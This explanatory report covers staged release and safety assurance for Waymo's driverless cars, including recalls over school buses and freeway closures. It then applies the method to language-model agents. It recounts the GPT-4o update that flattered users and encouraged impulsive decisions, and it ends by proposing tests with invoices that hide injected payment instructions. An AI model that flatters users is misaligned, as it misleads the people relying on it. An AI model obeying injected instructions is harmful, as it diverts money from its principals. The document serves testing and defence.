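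Everyone in this chain works for Waymo. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. This arrangement probably guards against honest mistakes better than against pressure to launch. Koopman (2023), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants outside stakeholders to help set the criteria and make the decision.

### What outsiders can check

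The published criteria's main limit is that they have no pass marks. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum scores. That order makes sense for a common standard, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own targets. An outsider who had every test result for a release still couldn't tell from this paper whether Waymo should have approved it. Collision avoidance is a partial exception, because Waymo has separately published the rule that the car must match its model driver in every group of scenarios. A company that wants to keep its targets from competitors could file them with a regulator before each evaluation, and an inspector could later compare them with the results and the decision.

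Some companies have invited outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages its safety case and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistants work. They confirmed that the safety case programme followed an industry guide and an international standard. The audit is evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and follows it, but not that a particular version is safe enough for Denver. Waymo (2024) had reported an earlier TÜV SÜD review of its work with emergency services, yet CNN's later investigation found disrupted emergency responses.

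In a three-month audit in 2026, the safety consultancy Edge Case looked more deeply into the evidence at Aurora, which makes driverless lorries. It reviewed the structure of the whole safety case, checked a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that these claims had solid evidence behind them. Sampling is sensible, but it can miss unsupported claims. If an auditor draws 60 claims at random from 1,000 and finds them all well supported, as many as 50 of the 1,000 could still be unsupported (at 95% confidence).

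Aurora hired Edge Case for the job, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. According to the announcement, he has no say in which projects Edge Case takes on or what its reports contain. A regulator would still do better to choose the auditor itself. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators ask whether the safety case has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors".

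Publication lets many more people look for mistakes, though companies usually publish less than an auditor sees. TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* covers a trial in two London boroughs. Aurora (2025) arranged its voluntary safety report to match its safety case. Favarò and colleagues (2023) called their account of Waymo's approach "a methods paper, not a results paper". When someone on a safety engineers' mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, Ladkin (2025) replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* that he didn't know.

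A local cyclist reading an abridged case might notice that it leaves out a busy cycle lane, which an auditor from another country could easily miss. The auditor, however, can inspect confidential test results that the cyclist can't see. Outsiders could also test the car itself, with something like the licence-style exam that Liu and colleagues propose.

### Using the release as a test

Approval relies on predictions, and a staged release checks them. Suppose Waymo expects the new version to strand ten cars in its first 100,000 miles. If it strands 25, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should stop widening the release even if nobody has been hurt. Favarò and colleagues describe extra monitoring during the staged release to see whether the cars perform as the reviewers expected.

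Web companies have long released software in stages. In a canary release, they send a new version to a small share of users and watch for errors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) contrasts the limits on these releases, such as a budget for errors, with the limits on robots, which must control force and avoid collisions. Restoring the old software can't undo a crash, so a driverless car needs more testing before even a small release than a shopping site, where a bad update might lose a few orders. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the canary stage after simulation, replay and a trial in which the new software doesn't control the machine.

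### Positive trust balance

Staged release needs a justification because the company puts a car on the road before it has strong statistical evidence that the car is safe. Koopman and Wagner (2020) offer one in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. At the time, both worked at Edge Case, which sells safety services to developers.

Even if a developer completed an unusually thorough programme of 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings, its autonomous cars would still meet some rare events for the first time in service. Requiring near certainty before release would therefore mean never releasing them.

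Koopman and Wagner propose that the *expected* risk must be acceptable at release, while some uncertainty may remain. For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a new car is half as dangerous as a human driver and a 10% chance that it is four times as dangerous. Its expected risk is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85

times the human risk. The car passes on average, but nobody should put 3,000 of them on the road until the company has dealt with the 10%.

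Their proposal has four parts:

- The developer tests, simulates and analyses as much as is practicable.
- It follows established engineering standards wherever they exist, and doesn't use the novelty of machine learning as an excuse for careless work on ordinary software.
- It monitors the cars in service, including near misses, and fixes the causes without waiting for crashes to accumulate.
- Its safety culture is strong enough that staff report problems and managers act on them.

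They recommend organising the monitoring around safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case. For example, if one claim is that the car gives way to fire engines with sirens on, the indicator counts the times the car fails to give way.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes, but a car can record only the ones it detects. If it fails to detect a cyclist it almost hits, its log won't include the near miss. A company's culture is also difficult to verify from outside. Koopman and Wagner warn against lowering the standard for release on the grounds that later updates will fix any bugs, but a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to do so.

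### Confidence bootstrapping

Positive trust balance doesn't specify how fast a fleet may grow. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this from how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They use this distance, which they call the confidence horizon, instead of trying to prove that the accident rate will always be tiny. Each stretch without an accident extends the horizon, which justifies the next stage.

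The assessor first states a prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of further accident-free driving, which depends only on that prior and on the ratio of future to past driving:

| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no accident | Prior needed for 95% confidence |
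|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |

In the example, the prior is 80% and the company accepts a 10% chance of an accident at each decision. One test car drives for a month without an accident, which supports three more car-months, so three cars can run in the second month. The total of four car-months then supports 12 more, and the company runs nine cars in the third month. After that, 13 accident-free car-months support another 39, enough to run nine cars for 4.3 months.

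Few people would believe that a driverless car has no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues instead assume 80% confidence that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, a fleet with that accident rate has at most about a 1% chance of an accident in its first 100 car-months, so treating the cars as faultless makes little difference. The approximation becomes less accurate as the fleet drives further.

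A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage rises with the square of time. Suppose past driving supports five times as much again. After *t* years, the total can then grow to six times its present value, which takes a further *h* years:

(t + h)² = 6t², so h = (√6 − 1)t ≈ 1.45t

One year of driving therefore supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. A sudden jump in production shortens this horizon further. In another example, two years of driving by five vehicles supports 600 more vehicle-months. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but a fleet that grows by ten vehicles a month uses it up in about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year shortens the horizon less.

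The method assumes a record with no accidents, so a single accident invalidates the argument. It also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings don't change. Bishop and colleagues think it is suitable throughout the lives of vehicles in controlled places, such as mines and factories. For cars on public roads, it can be used only in the early period and between updates, unless the company can show that each update made the car no less safe.

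Koopman rejects the approach for public roads. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that it exposes road users to undue risk and that staged releases of updates have the same problem. The conclusion in a summary of the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), is that "they won't work the way you hope they will".

He is right about deaths, which are so rare that a first stage without any can't justify a bigger one. The method of Bishop and colleagues shows how strong a prior the company needs, but it can't provide that prior.

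Koopman would instead use the safety case to justify each stage of the release. One way would be to list the assumptions behind the next stage, such as how often the cars fail to give way to fire engines, and widen the release only if the measured indicators support them. These events are common enough to measure early, but someone still has to show that they are related to serious crashes.

### How large the first stage should be

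Suppose a new version has a fault that causes one failure per million miles, and the fleet drives 3 million miles a week. If 2% of the cars get the new version, they drive 60,000 miles a week and take about 17 weeks to produce one expected failure. The full fleet would take just over two days. After 17 weeks, there is still a 37% chance that the small group has had no failure.

Whether a faulty update runs on the full fleet or on 2% of it, one failure happens before the company starts investigating. The small stage reduces the number of failures that follow during the investigation. If the company takes three days to find the cause and restore the old version, a full fleet has another 1.3 failures on average, while the 2% group has 0.03.

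A small first stage is far more valuable when the fault is common. Suppose the failure happens once every 10,000 miles. The 2% group has its first failure after about a day and two or three more during the three-day response. A full fleet has its first within about half an hour and about 130 more over the same three-day response. A small first stage can catch faults like these that disrupt ordinary driving. Bombarda and colleagues mention a Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power and a Tesla update that often disabled Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

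When the new version is better, widening its release slowly leads to more failures. If the old version fails twice per million miles and the new one about once, the 98% of the fleet that keeps the old version for 17 weeks will drive nearly 50 million miles and have nearly 50 more failures than it would with the new one. With monthly releases, about four versions would also be in service at once, and each would need its own tests and records.

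A schedule that widens quickly is a reasonable compromise. One week at 2%, one at 10% and one at 50% add up to 1.86 million miles and give an 84% chance of at least one failure before full release. The 2% week exposes common faults, and the higher mileage in later weeks gives rarer ones more chance to appear. Tracking near misses can shorten the process. If there are 40 for every failure, the 2% group should have two or three a week, and a doubling of that rate would be noticeable within about a month.

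Starting with cars in quiet suburbs makes the first stage safer but gives little evidence of how the new version performs in the city centre. Choosing cars at random from the whole fleet allows a fairer comparison with the old version. The company could start in the suburbs for a few days to catch major faults, then switch to a random group.

### After the release

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to restore the old version (rollback). A company should know how long a rollback takes before it needs to do one.

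Monitors in the car check whether conditions are still inside the operational design domain (ODD). If the limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour, a rain sensor can trigger the fallback when rain exceeds it. This works for conditions that engineers have named and can measure. When a car meets something nobody foresaw, it may not recognise that it is outside its ODD, which Koopman and Wagner count among the basic uncertainties. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may also miss black ice, because an icy road can look like any other wet road.

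Salako and Muhammad describe a simple fallback that takes over when a separate checker rejects the main software's plan. This can protect against some bad decisions, but if the main software and the checker use the same dirty camera, the checker may approve a path through a pedestrian. Bishop and colleagues add that some hazards are subtle to detect and hard to resolve, and that nobody can measure a checker's effectiveness separately from the car it supervises. The fallback also needs somewhere safe to take the car, since stopping in a freeway lane can itself cause a crash.

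Incident reports pick up problems that the car didn't recognise. Waymo's field safety programme takes reports from employees, riders, suppliers and the public. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) called for reports on injuries, crashes, broken traffic rules and disruption to emergency services, and for audits of what companies report about themselves. Reports still miss events that nobody connects with the car. For example, if a cyclist swerves to avoid a driverless taxi and falls around the corner, the fall may never be reported.

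Rolling back to the old version limits the damage once somebody has found a fault, but it can't detect one. It also brings back every fault that the update fixed, and the old version may not work with new cameras or maps. If the surroundings have changed since the old version last drove, its test results may no longer apply.

When a problem has shown up on only one kind of road, the company can stop driving on those roads and keep the rest of the service running, as Waymo did with freeways in 2026. This helps only if the problem is in fact limited to those roads. If cars misread roadworks on freeways, they may also misread them on city streets, and withdrawing from freeways sends more cars onto those streets.

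### The public as test subjects

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, and those in the London trial that TRL describes had to attend safety briefings, but pedestrians who cross in front of the car have not agreed to take part in a trial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, a co-author of a book on driverless cars compares road trials with drug trials and finds it odd that road testing continues after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial.

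The usual reply is that people are already dying in crashes with human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that driverless cars improve as they drive more miles in more places, so delaying their release may also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) goes further, suggesting that releasing cars that drive slightly worse than humans could eventually save more lives if it speeds up their improvement. It also notes that early crashes could cause a public backlash.

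For an established fleet the reply is strong. The independent study that TechSpot reported found 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers, so Waymo probably made the average person on those streets safer. The reply is weaker for a new developer with no such record, and weakest for the argument about cars that start out worse, because today's pedestrians would have to accept extra danger for the benefit of future ones.

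An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If total deaths in a city fell from 100 to 60 but cyclist deaths rose from 10 to 15, cyclists would have good reason to object. Koopman (2024) therefore calls for a rule against increasing the risk to any group, with extra effort to protect vulnerable ones. The company can check this during a staged release only if it counts events separately for each group, and collecting enough data takes longer for small groups.

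Large drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. Before a release, a company could similarly set limits that would halt it, such as three collisions with cyclists in the first million miles, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce them.

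## Two software fixes after which the failure came back

Waymo has twice found a fault in service, corrected it, tested the correction, released it in steps, and then seen the same failure again. The first case involved stopped school buses and the second involved closed freeway lanes. Official filings give enough dates to compare the possible explanations, but they omit most of the numbers needed to choose between them.

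### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. The federal regulator NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

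The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from the cameras on its own buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but by 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes in the recordings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The district wrote in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal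 school bus passing*.

By then Waymo had found a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of failure, in which an existing feature causes trouble only after another part of the software changes.

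Engineers wrote a software fix in October. On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule. After what the company called "successful validation", Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. In US law a recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, so Waymo could file one for cars it had already updated. It reported no collisions and 12 related citations.

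The five passes after Waymo's assurance are weak evidence that the fix failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district's 19 videos end on 14 November. All five passes therefore happened during the rollout, when some cars still had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the fix may have worked in the cars that had it.

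The passes after 17 November are much stronger evidence. On 1 December a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district then lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that another two or three violations followed. By mid-January there had been 24 violations in total.

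The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, examined the pass of 12 January. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is based partly on video. An empty Waymo car met a school bus on a four-lane road and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

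In November 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

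### Why cars kept passing buses

The record best supports a second fault with the same outcome. On 12 January the car waited, asked for help and drove on after getting a wrong answer, not because it thought it was blocking the bus. Other causes may also be older than the fault that Waymo fixed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025. Austin's count goes back to August, but the first pass that Waymo links to the fault was on 22 September. At least seven of Austin's first 19 passes are also missing from the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault, though Waymo may not have received or classified every citation by then.

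The January case also shows that human staff can cause the failure. A test of the driving software alone might have scored that encounter as a success, because the car stopped and asked a remote assistant. But this is one incident, and nobody has published how many of the others involved an assistant, or why the assistant in this case answered no. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have misread a clear one, and these problems would need different remedies. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in each incident, which should help distinguish the two causes.

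Local differences could plausibly explain the failures. Waymo told The Independent, in *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", so its engineers evidently thought these might matter. State laws also differ on whether drivers must stop on four-lane roads. Los Angeles schools had no documented incidents. That could be because the problem is specific to Austin's buses or roads, or because Austin, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, was watching more closely.

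Tests built too closely around known incidents could also explain the later passes of school buses. The main correction dealt with one mechanism, and Waymo began installing it six days after deciding to release it. However, the software also included other improvements around school buses. The recall filing doesn't describe the validation, so the tests could have included a large and varied set of simulated buses.

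Greater exposure is harder to assess. Austin's total rose by five in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, that is one pass per school week, down from 1.5. If the rate had stayed at 1.5, there would be about a 24% chance of five or fewer passes in five school weeks. Waymo may be right that it had seen "material improvement", but these figures can't confirm it.

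NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that more than a few cases remained. If its count includes Austin's first 19 passes, it must also include at least 20 later ones, and Austin had reported only five of those by mid-January. But the finding doesn't show that the fix made matters worse. Suppose there were 20 passes in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most came afterwards, yet the weekly number fell by more than half. If the cars also met twice as many buses each week after the fix, the rate per bus fell by more than three-quarters.

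Waymo also said that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 200 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week was less than 1% of the total. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than that share of the traffic meeting stopped buses. Nobody outside the company can check the comparison without knowing how much of that traffic was Waymo's.

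### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better procedures for learning about closures and responding to them.

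On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

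The cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the next recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

| Remedy | What Waymo changed | Next reported entries |
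|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Procedures for learning about closures and responding to them | Seven on 18 May |
| June 2026 | Recognition of construction zones, their priority over other hazards, and speed inside them; more remote assistance | Eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November 2026 | An update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three on 9 November |

That week California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. When Rivers (2026) described the filing on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo still had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

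Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, but eleven is a small sample. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of no collisions in eleven entries. The company also points to its overall record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but an average over millions of miles of ordinary driving is little use for estimating the danger to a road crew behind cones.

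### Why cars entered closed lanes again

The cars had at least two faults in spring. The Phoenix cars missed signs on a ramp, and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. Better information about planned closures could prevent the first kind of entry but do little for a car that misjudges cones. The change of city may have exposed the second fault, but local differences explain the autumn entries less well, because the three on 9 November were again through cones and that problem had already occurred in California in May.

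Those three entries look like a return of the May fault, at least in part. They could also have a new cause, such as a different error in the recognition software, but the descriptions are too brief to tell. The autumn incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Some of them may therefore be failures of a system with different sensors, and the June results were not direct evidence about that system.

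More entries followed each of the three remedies, as one would expect if engineers kept testing against the closures where the cars had already failed. This pattern suggests but doesn't prove that they did, since Waymo hasn't published the tests. The record also doesn't show whether staff failed to log a closure in the system or gave a car bad advice. Either is possible, because the remedies relied partly on operational procedures and remote assistance.

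Judging how well the June fix worked requires knowing how many closures the cars met, and the dates alone support almost any conclusion. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which suggests that the June fix did little. But each of these periods begins and ends with an incident or a reporting date. If there were no entries between 25 June and the end of September, there were 11 in the 138 days after freeway driving resumed, about a quarter of the spring's daily rate. The fleet had grown by then, so the cars may have met many more closures than in spring, or they may have met far fewer during the summer, while service was still returning.

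### What a fix has to show

Testers should define the failure by its outcome. Waymo's recall filing defined the school bus defect by its cause, a car moving on because it calculated that it was in the way. Under that definition, the pass of 12 January doesn't count against the fix. NHTSA's information request covered any pass while the stop arm was out. That is a better basis for judging a fix because the danger to a child is the same whatever the cause.

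The fix then has to work on variants that the engineers who wrote it have not seen. One team could write the fix from half the recorded incidents while another keeps the rest for the final test and adds new cases. For school buses, the second team might vary the make of bus, the pattern of lights, the width of the road and the direction of approach, and include other drivers who pass illegally. It should also test the remote assistants by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the assistants are wrong less than once in 1,000 answers.

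The next step is to measure the failure rate per encounter. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose that 3,000 of these are with stopped buses, and the company wants to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 encounters with no illegal passes, which takes ten weeks if the software doesn't change. Driving beside a moving bus doesn't test whether a car stops for a stopped one, so the company has to say which encounters it counts. NHTSA asked for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. The count of failures also needs an independent check where possible, because Austin's bus drivers reported none of the passes that cameras on their buses recorded.

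Finally, the company or regulator should state, before the test begins, how many encounters the fix must handle before restrictions end. Suppose cars running the old software entered a closed lane at one in every 100 freeway closures. If the fix did nothing, the cars would still have a 61% chance of passing 50 closures without an entry, but only a 5% chance of passing 300. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 3,000 closures without an entry. These should be different closures, because seven cars making the same mistake at the same cones provide little more information than one.

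A fleet that is barred from freeways can't collect this evidence in ordinary service, so the cars would need supervisors on board. If a region had 30 new closures a week, reaching 300 would take ten weeks. If a car enters a closure during the test, the company should correct the software again and restart the count. Otherwise, it could keep driving until it had a run without an entry.

In Austin, the school district wanted Waymo off the roads at school times until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law. No test can provide that guarantee, and Waymo kept driving, relying on its own assurance. Both sides could have checked progress toward a required number of encounters without a violation, with supervisors in the cars during school hours until the cars reached that number.

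## Applying the procedure to AI agents built on language models

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks. A shop might use one to answer customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. Like a driverless taxi company, the shop needs to know which of its test results still hold after the agent is updated or given a new job.

### What counts as a version and as a site

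An agent's version includes the model's weights, the system prompt (instructions the model reads before each conversation), the tools the agent can call, the contents of its memory, and the serving software that runs the model on the developer's computers. The shop writes some of the instructions and chooses the tools. The model's developer can change the weights or the serving software overnight without telling the shop.

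A model's name doesn't identify a version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. It didn't proactively announce the last one because it expected the change to be subtle.

An agent's site is the tools, data, permissions and people it works with. Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to the accounts department to pay suppliers. The model's weights stay the same, but the agent now reads invoices, some of them from fraudsters, and a misread figure could cost £40,000 instead of £40. Tools belong partly to the version and partly to the site. For example, the payment tool's description, which the model reads, is part of the version, while the bank's system behind the tool is part of the site, and the bank can change it at any time.

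### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

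The fault came from a combination of changes. In the last phase of training, software scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

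OpenAI's automated tests of the finished version generally looked good, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have caught the flattery, because people often approve of an assistant that agrees with them, and a trial ten times as large would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

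OpenAI already had a requirement against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for its models' behaviour has an entire section against it. Car engineers trace changes using a table that links each requirement to its tests. Such a table would have shown that no test covered the flattery requirement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the measurements were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Testers will have vague doubts about many good versions too, so it isn't obvious that such a doubt should block a release. It would be better to turn the doubt into a test. For example, the team could give the old and new versions the same 300 bad business plans and count how many each one praises.

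OpenAI had previously used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when user trials look good.

### Faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three faults in the software and settings used to run the models. The postmortem is dated 17 September in the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

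| Fault | What went wrong | Start | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some short requests went to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Word selection | The software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | Late August | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

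The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some users much more often than average.

The word-selection fault appeared after a repair in August, when engineers rewrote code that had caused a similar problem. They believed they had removed the cause, so they took out a workaround they had added in December 2024. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the compiler that translates the code for Google's chips. This bug appeared only under certain loads and settings, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

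Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and initial releases to small groups missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the faults hardly changed its test scores, which were noisy anyway. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made users' complaints look contradictory. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system, where a routing fault can show up.

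Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who tested the model through one service would therefore have had poor evidence about its performance through another, even though the model's name was the same.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random. One different word early on can lead an agent to run a different search, open a different file and reach a different result. Each test task therefore has a success rate, which a single run can't measure. The wording of the answer also varies, so it is usually better to check the outcome, such as whether the right customer received the right refund and nothing else changed.

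Suppose the old version completes 95% of its tasks and the new one 90%. The new version then fails twice as often. A customer who gives the agent ten tasks in a row would have a 60% chance of ten successes with the old version and a 35% chance with the new one.

A small test will often miss this. If the team runs the new version 20 times, there is a 39% chance that it succeeds at least 19 times and so appears to be as good as before. The number of runs needed for each version is about

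n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In this example

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

so the team needs about 430 runs of each version. For a 90% chance of detection it needs about 580. With only 100 runs of each, the chance of detection is about 27%.

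If the team already knows the old rate precisely from thousands of earlier runs, about 185 runs of the new version are enough. This holds only if the tasks, the grading and the test copies of the tools are unchanged. A shop could use this method to watch for unannounced changes by running 60 test tasks every night, and would have enough data after just over three nights.

The formula treats every run as independent, but some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the team has 100 fixed tasks. The old version always completes 90 of them and completes the other 10 half the time, while the new version always completes 80 and completes the other 20 half the time. The totals are again 95% and 90%, but about 235 runs of each version, spread evenly over the tasks, are enough because most tasks have the same result every time. The result applies only to those 100 tasks. If every task either always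 succeeded or always failed, running each one ten times would add nothing, so the team needs more tasks rather than more repeats to draw conclusions about customers' requests in general.

The routing fault would have been far harder to detect. If every misrouted request had failed, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a 95% success rate to about 94.2%. Detecting that drop would have taken about 14,000 runs before the change and 14,000 after it, and the test requests would have had to pass through the same routing as customers' requests. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, about 75 runs before and 75 after would have been enough.

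Teams also have to allow for false alarms. A team that checks 50 types of task separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 92% chance of at least one even if nothing has changed. It can retest the types that look worse with fresh runs before blocking the release. An average can also hide negative flips, as it can with driving software, so the team should look at which tasks got worse as well as at the average.

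The 3/p rule for road deaths also applies to an agent's rare and serious errors. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong customer's records less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs in which this never happens.

### Testing an agent in a new job

The shop can prepare to move the agent to the accounts department much as a taxi company prepares for Denver. It lists what is new, such as foreign currencies, duplicate invoices and suppliers who change their bank details, and writes tasks for each. It can run these tasks on a copy of the accounts system that holds no real money. Some tasks should include an attack, such as an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account.

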